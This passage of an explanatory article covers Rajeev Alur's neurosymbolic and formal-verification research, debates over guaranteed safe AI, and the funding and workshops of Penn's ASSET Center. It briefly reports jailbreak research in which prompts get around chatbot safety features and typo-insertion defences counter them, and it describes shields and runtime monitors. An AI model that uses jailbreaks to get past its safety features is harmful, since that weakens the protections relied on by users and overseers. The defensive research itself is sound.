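In another example from the slides, ChatGPT read a short story about a family and failed to work out that Sheila is Ruth's niece. In Alur's alternative, a language model extracts the relationships that the story mentions, and logical rules derive the rest. Language models have since become much better at reasoning, so examples like this are weak evidence that symbols improve accuracy. They are better evidence for the point about explanation, because a reader can see from the rules that the derivation assumes Sheila and her sister have the same father, which the story never says.

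An explanation can still mislead if a symbol doesn't mean what its name suggests. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, discuss a driving system that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. If it learns only from the decision to stop, it may classify pedestrians as red lights and still make correct decisions. The mistake becomes dangerous when someone reuses the network in an emergency vehicle that is allowed to cross red lights. The sepsis system is less prone to this problem because the hospital later measures the patient's creatinine, and engineers can compare it with the forecast.

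### Learning symbols from final answers

Often the training data contain only the final answer. *CTSketch*, by Choi, Solko-Breslin and colleagues including Alur (2025), addresses this case. In the standard test, a network is given several images of handwritten digits and only their sum. The network produces a probability for each possible digit in each image. To learn from the sum, the training algorithm must use these probabilities to calculate how likely the digits are to add up to the correct total, which in principle means going through every combination of digits. Four images have 10,000 combinations, and 1,024 images have 10¹⁰²⁴.

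CTSketch avoids this in two ways. First, the user splits the program into smaller ones. Adding 1,024 digits, for example, becomes ten rounds of adding pairs, and each round needs only a table of sums of two numbers. The table for the last round is still large, with about 21 million entries in 4,609 rows and 4,609 columns.

The second step compresses, or "sketches", each table. Every entry in an addition table is a row number plus a column number, so two narrow matrices with about 18,000 entries in total can reproduce the whole table. Multiplying the network's probabilities by these matrices gives the expected sum of each pair. CTSketch turns that number into a probability distribution centered on it and passes the distribution to the next round. At the end, it compares the expected total with the true one and adjusts the network. CTSketch uses the sketches only for training. Afterwards, the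 system takes the most likely digit for each image and runs the ordinary addition program.

Choi and colleagues compared CTSketch with five other methods. The figures are the percentage of sums that were exactly right:

| Number of digits | CTSketch | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 92.2 | 94.1 |
| 16 | 83.8 | 83.0 |
| 64 | 47.1 | 44.4 |
| 256 | 7.8 | 0.9 |
| 1,024 | 2.7 | 1.2 |

According to the abstract, accuracy is high on tasks with over a thousand inputs, but with 1,024 digits the total is wrong 97 percent of the time. The network's achievement is learning to read digits at all from such weak feedback. It recognized 93.7 percent of individual digits, compared with 17.9 percent for the runner-up, A-NeSI. Even at 93.7 percent, it would almost never read a thousand digits without a mistake, so the few correct totals must come mostly from errors that cancel out.

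Addition is also unusually easy to compress. For handwritten formulas with up to seven symbols, the smallest sketch was too crude for the network to learn from. With a larger sketch, the network reached 95 percent accuracy in 70 minutes, while with the full table it was still at about 80 percent after 90 minutes. The main limitation is that users have to split a large program by hand, which Choi and colleagues say may be difficult or impossible for complex tasks.

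Alur has also applied temporal logic to the output of networks. In *LogSTOP*, Khare, Okamoto and colleagues (2025) take a detector's score for each frame of a video and calculate a score for a formula such as "a car is always present until a pedestrian appears". On a benchmark of 7,468 video samples, their method's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on matches and on non-matches) was 79 percent, at least 16 points higher than that of the large vision-language models they tested. The score is a true probability only if frames are independent, which they acknowledge is rarely the case, so LogSTOP doesn't provide a guarantee, though it is a good way to search video.

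### Whether formal verification can make AI safe

Alur's work is part of a wider debate, in which two papers by other researchers have made influential cases for verification. In *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2022) list five challenges: modeling the environment, writing specifications, modeling the learned components, making the tools scale, and designing systems that are correct by construction. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that an AI system should come with a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a proof, possibly probabilistic, that the system meets the specification in that model.

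Verisig has all three on a small scale. The equations of the car are the world model, the required reward of 90 is the safety specification, and Flow* is the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues want the same for AI systems with far broader abilities, and there are three main objections to this.

Scale is one obstacle to verification. The closed-loop benchmarks of 2026 have controllers with tens or hundreds of neurons, while language models have billions of parameters. Researchers often respond by verifying something smaller than the network. Watson and colleagues replace the network with a table of error rates. Marra and colleagues describe shields, which check each action against a formal specification and block or correct violations before they take effect. A shield can work with a network of any size, but its guarantee depends on assumptions about perception and the environment.

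Marra and colleagues also point to AI that writes formal proofs, citing AlphaProof and systems that combine language models with Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. Nobody has to trust the AI that wrote such a proof, because Lean will reject a faulty one. Lean can't check proofs written in ordinary prose. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, including Alur, asked six language models to judge competition-level proofs that human experts had already graded. The models' balanced accuracy ranged from 77 to 88 percent. Combining 12 judgments made under varied instructions brought some smaller models up to the level of the frontier models, but even the best models made too many mistakes to replace a formal checker.

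Machine-written proofs weaken the objection about scale, especially for ordinary software, where the main obstacle has been the human labor of writing them. An AI could also replace part of a network with a conventional program and prove that program correct. The gain is less certain for large networks. Sasaki and colleagues note that neural network verification is NP-complete, and most complexity theorists would expect some safe networks to have no short proof of safety, no matter how capable the prover is.

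The second objection is that models of the world are unreliable, and better provers don't change this. If Boeing's images had all come from sunny days, even a flawless proof would not have covered what happens in the dark. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry suggest making the assumptions about the environment explicit and monitoring them while the system runs. This helps if the monitor can recognize that an assumption has failed and the system can then do something safe, such as stopping, which a taxiing airplane can do but one in flight can't.

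The third objection is that some important properties have no formula. Nobody can define "this image contains a pedestrian" in terms of pixels. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry recommend specifying the behavior of the whole system instead, for instance by requiring a car to keep a minimum distance from objects around it. That works well for collisions, but nobody has a formula for driving considerately, manipulating a user or giving harmful advice. An AI could draft one, and Lean could check a proof that a system satisfies it, but people would still have to decide whether the formula captures what they meant.

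## How Alur's ideas shape the ASSET Center

In medicine, doctors and patients are usually best placed to judge whether a requirement is the right one, but few of them write formulas. Since the summer of 2022, Alur has directed the ASSET Center, which brings clinicians and computer scientists together and is part of Penn Engineering's Innovation in Data Engineering and Science (IDEAS) initiative. Its goal is for designers to be able to guarantee that an AI-enabled system does what they designed it to do, and for users to be able to trust it to do what they expect.

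Formal methods traditionally aim to give designers guarantees. Users' trust is harder to define, because most users can't read a proof and the proved property may not be the one they care about. When the ASSET Center announced its launch, Alur said that trustworthiness "depends on the person who needs to trust it". He said a patient whose device delivers medication automatically may care more about safety, while a clinician who receives an AI diagnosis may care more about the reasons for it. The patient's concern can be written as a specification, such as "never exceed the maximum dose", but the clinician's is harder to formalize because the value of an explanation depends partly on what the clinician already knows.

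The center chose medicine as its first area of application. One of its first workshops was about whether trustworthy AI for patients was unrealistic, and another was about whether caregivers would ever trust AI recommendations.

By about the end of 2023, the ASSET Center had more than 40 faculty members and 50 students. Alur listed their expertise as core machine learning, statistics, natural language processing and formal methods. Some of their work has little to do with logic. Eric Wong, for example, studies jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a chatbot's safety features. Wong and colleagues wrote an algorithm that cut the success rate of certain jailbreaks from 80 percent to less than 1 percent by inserting small typos into each request. They measured that drop only on the attacks they tested, so it doesn't prove that a new kind of attack would fail.

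### Grants, student funding and events

Professors largely choose their own research, so the director of a university center influences them mainly by offering money and introductions. ASSET's first funding program offered seed grants of $100,000 a year for health care research, jointly with Penn's medical school and its Institute for Biomedical Informatics. According to the ASSET Center, a committee from engineering and medicine chose seven projects from 18 applications, judging them on clinical relevance, AI foundations and potential impact. Six more projects followed in June 2024. Alur explained the program's purpose in Pappas (2024), *Six Interdisciplinary Projects Receive Support from ASSET Center Seed Grants*. He said machine-learning researchers who don't know medicine can produce clinically useless tools, while medical researchers can run into basic problems of explanation and trust.

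Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, has paid for doctoral students every year since 2023. Fischler (2023), in *Amazon Provides Gift to 10 Penn Engineering PhD students*, reported the first gift. The increase to $840,000 came in 2025, and the sum stayed the same in 2026. Alur has advised one of the students each year:

| Year | AWS funding | Students | Topic of Alur's student |
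|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $700,000 | 10 | Robustness and interpretability of deep learning |
| 2024 | $700,000 | 10 | Neurosymbolic learning with black-box programs |
| 2025 | $840,000 | 12 | Safe reinforcement learning for long robotic tasks |
| 2026 | $840,000 | 12 | Neurosymbolic learning, with clinical applications |

The total is $3.08 million for 44 places, or $70,000 per place. Alur's students in the last three rows, Alaia Solko-Breslin, Christopher Watson and Seewon Choi, also worked on CTSketch or the study of taxiing airplanes.

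Alur's largest recent grant is separate from these programs. Healthcare Innovation's *Penn Researchers Seek to Develop More Accurate, Transparent AI Systems* (2024) describes a four-year, $7 million award from ARPA-H, a federal agency for health research. Alur leads the project, which aims to help clinicians predict how patients will respond to treatment, starting with breast cancer, heart attacks and sepsis. The award is more than twice what AWS has given the center's students in four years.

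The center's first annual symposium, on October 6, 2023, drew more than 100 people to discuss trustworthy AI for health care. Penn Engineering's *ASSET/IBI Symposium on Trustworthy AI for Health Care* (2023) lists Alur as one of five organizers, three of whom came from the medical school. The center scheduled another health care symposium for April 2025. By April 2026, the event was a joint effort of five centers, according to the Warren Center's *Penn AI in Medicine Symposium*. In *Previewing University-wide programming for Penn's third annual AI Month* (2026), Alur told The Daily Pennsylvanian that it would focus on social responsibility and on using AI to improve health.

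ASSET also runs a weekly seminar. In a sample of ten talks from Penn Engineering's archive, four have language models in the title, including the only one about symbolic reasoning. The center focused more on Alur's own interests in May 2025, when it hosted NeuS, a conference on neurosymbolic systems.

### The 2025 workshop on safe AI

Alur's clearest attempt to influence research beyond Penn was a one-day workshop that ASSET hosted on February 26, 2025. It was also a meeting for the lead researchers in Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES), a National Science Foundation (NSF) program. NSF ran SLES with the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, and budgeted $20 million for it over 2023 and 2024. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to the program as part of its work on risks from advanced AI.

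In its call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), NSF required applicants to say in plain English what safety means for the whole system, identify their assumptions about the environment, and provide techniques for establishing how far the safety properties hold. This is close to how Alur works, but NSF accepted rigorous empirical evidence in place of proofs and acknowledged that verifying a learned component for every possible input might be impossible. In the first round, NSF awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects. Two involved Penn, including one on specification-guided RL.

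Most SLES researchers came from control theory, cyber-physical systems or formal methods, which are also Alur's fields. In their report on the workshop, Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025), *Science of Safe AI*, explain that they therefore invited two other groups. Machine-learning theorists work on learning algorithms that come with guarantees from the start, and language researchers try to make large models more factual and more logical. The agenda, the ASSET Center's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI*, gives broadening SLES as a goal. NSF had excluded research on defending systems against adversaries, for example, but attacks were the subject of one of the workshop's four discussion groups:

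- "Defining safety", under Hadas Kress-Gazit of Cornell, asked what assurance people need and which safety properties researchers can formalize.
- "Design for safety", under René Vidal of Penn, asked how to make safety a goal of training alongside accuracy.
- "Safety analysis", under Corina Păsăreanu of Carnegie Mellon and NASA Ames, compared worst-case and statistical guarantees.
- "Attacks and defenses", under Greg Durrett of the University of Texas at Austin, covered language models and AI agents.

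Alur and the four group leaders wrote the report based on these discussions. They want AI safety research to bring together four communities. Researchers in human-AI interaction would find out what guarantees people want in a given setting. Machine-learning theorists would design algorithms that can provide those guarantees, and developers of foundation models (large models that serve many purposes) would build safety goals and defenses into their systems. Formal methods researchers would develop tools for checking that the finished system meets the requirements others have worked out.

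The participants found no single definition of safety. Some definitions concern the state of the system, such as "the quadrotor never hits the ceiling", and temporal logic handles these well. Others concern adversaries or the people who use the system. If safety is defined in terms of users, a model is unsafe if it gives the right answer for the wrong reasons or can't communicate its limitations. Context matters too, since a robot that spills water in a lab does less harm than one that spills it in the home of a person who needs assistance. According to the report, formal methods can already express rich safety requirements in some contexts, but not in all. The participants asked for specification languages that could combine absolute rules with statistical ones and perhaps express whether people feel safe. It isn't obvious that a feeling of safety belongs in a specification, because people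 can feel safe in a dangerous car.

Alur and colleagues write that formal verification has "serious scalability challenges" and often can't deal with properties that depend on meaning, such as whether an image contains a pedestrian. Strong bounds on the behavior of language models are also hard to obtain in practice. The participants suggested having language models help by drafting requirements or generating proofs.

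The report calls statistical guarantees more feasible for complex systems, though they risk missing rare events. In health care, the assumptions these guarantees make about the data may fail, because each new patient might differ from everyone in the training data. Engineers also struggle to combine statistical guarantees with proofs about ordinary software. For instance, if a proof about a braking program assumes that the camera always detects obstacles, a camera that misses one in 10,000 violates that assumption. Worst-case analysis can make a system less safe, because a system that allows for every conceivable danger may become too cautious. A car that brakes hard for every shadow, for example, could be hit from behind.

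Falsification is one way to look for rare failures. An algorithm searches for a run that violates the specification, without trying to prove that none exists. Moshe Vardi's talk at the workshop was about moving from verification to falsification for systems with neural controllers. Falsification still uses a formal specification, but it can't guarantee that the system meets it, because the search may miss a failure.

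### Whether industry neglects safety

The report also argues that safety is a lower priority for the AI industry because companies find it hard to make money from, and that this makes it a good subject for publicly funded academic research. The report offers no evidence for this conclusion, and its authors had an interest in reaching it, since they are academics and the workshop was for researchers with public funding.

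In September 2026, OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its researchers had raised safety concerns during testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. This counts against the simple view that AI companies put safety last, since a company that did so would have released the model. OpenAI may have been protecting its reputation or its customers, but that would mean safety has commercial value.

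AWS is a counterexample closer to Alur's field, because it sells products based on automated reasoning, in which a computer proves logical statements. In an interview with theCUBE, Byron Cook of AWS discussed two of these products: IAM Access Analyzer, which checks who can access data in the cloud, and Bedrock Guardrails, which checks the inputs and outputs of language models. The ASSET Center's *AWS ASSET Trustworthy AI Symposium* program for September 2026 listed Cook as the keynote speaker.

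A narrower claim is still plausible. Companies pay for safety when a failure would damage a product or when customers will buy the protection, but they have less reason to pay for basic theory that their competitors could use for free. Competition may also limit how much any one company does for safety. According to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic joined other industry leaders that September in calling for slower AI development and stronger safety measures. They would have less need to call for this publicly if each company could slow down alone without losing ground to competitors. A better test would compare companies' spending on safety research with their spending on making models more capable, which none of this evidence shows.

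### How much of the center's work uses formal methods

The center's choice of projects shows Alur's influence better than its mission statement does. The following table sorts the 13 seed grants from both rounds and the 12 AWS fellows of 2026, using the ASSET Center's descriptions of the fellows. Each project appears once, although several would fit in two rows.

| Main method or goal | AWS fellows, 2026 | Seed grants |
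|---|---|---|
| Measuring uncertainty or giving guarantees for predictions | 4 | 2 |
| Interpretability and explanation | 2 | 6 |
| Neurosymbolic programs | 1 | 1 |
| AI for code and theorem proving | 1 | 0 |
| Other | 4 | 4 |

The neurosymbolic fellow is Choi, Alur's student. Marcus Min builds benchmarks that test how well AI agents write code and prove theorems, so only part of the project concerns formal proof. Counting more generously, one might add Zixuan Yi, who combines language models with relational algebra, the mathematics behind database queries. The neurosymbolic seed grant went to Mayur Naik and Ravi Parikh, who planned to imitate the steps of a clinician's diagnosis to predict which cancer patients would die within 180 days. None of the 25 descriptions mentions model checking or a plan to verify a neural network.

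Guarantees are much more common than formal methods. Several fellows study uncertainty, and Ryan Chan's project uses conformal inference, a technique that attaches a statistical guarantee to the output of any model. Suppose a model estimates how likely each of several diseases is for a patient:

1. An engineer takes 99 past patients whose diagnoses are known and gives each a score, which is higher the less likely the model considered the true disease.
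2. The 90th-smallest score becomes the cutoff.
3. For a new patient, the system scores every disease in the same way and lists all those at or below the cutoff.

The list contains the true disease with probability at least 90 percent, even if the model is bad, though a bad model will produce long lists. The proof needs no formal specification of the disease and no analysis of the network, but it assumes that the new patient comes from the same population as the 99. The 90 percent is an average over patients, so the list could be wrong far more often for people with an unusual condition.

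Another fellow, Jiuyao Lu, works on a different kind of worst-case guarantee from those in model checking. Lu studies sequential predictions and tries to bound their regret, which is how much worse the resulting decisions turn out than those of the best simple strategy in hindsight. A worst-case bound on regret holds for any sequence of data, even one that an adversary has chosen. But regret only measures performance relative to the available strategies, so if they all do badly, the decisions can have low regret and still be dangerous.

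Explanation is the most common goal among the seed grants, which fits Alur's remark about what clinicians want. One project, on reading X-rays, uses concept bottlenecks, which require a network to first detect features that a physician would recognize and then base its diagnosis on them. This resembles Alur's sepsis system, where a network forecasts familiar measurements and a program computes the score. The table may therefore understate how much the center's projects have in common with Alur's ideas. The resemblance is weak evidence of his influence, though, because a machine-learning researcher could easily arrive at such a design independently.

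The share of projects close to Alur's methods has not obviously grown. Two of the ten students in 2023 worked on neurosymbolic learning, compared with one of ten in 2024 and one of 12 in 2026. In 2025 the ASSET Center added two places for research on logical reasoning and AI, but Alur attributed these to interest from AWS's Automated Reasoning group. When he announced the 2026 fellows, he said the center had selected them to explore newer kinds of AI, such as agents and systems that handle several types of data.

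Alur did not choose the projects alone. In 2024, faculty members proposed the students, and an ASSET committee selected them with input from AWS (Pappas, 2024, *Penn Engineering Ph.D. Students Receive Funding from Amazon to Advance Trustworthy AI*). Each student has an adviser with a separate research program. Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth, for instance, advised students on fairness, data markets and uncertainty in the first two rounds, and nothing suggests that they chose these topics because of Alur. The SLES program shows that people well beyond Penn also wanted precise guarantees.

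Alur's influence is easier to see in the events he organized and the projects he leads. He organized the 2025 workshop, which brought together researchers who prove properties of robots and researchers who study chatbots. He also leads the ARPA-H project, and the center lists specification-guided RL among its research projects.
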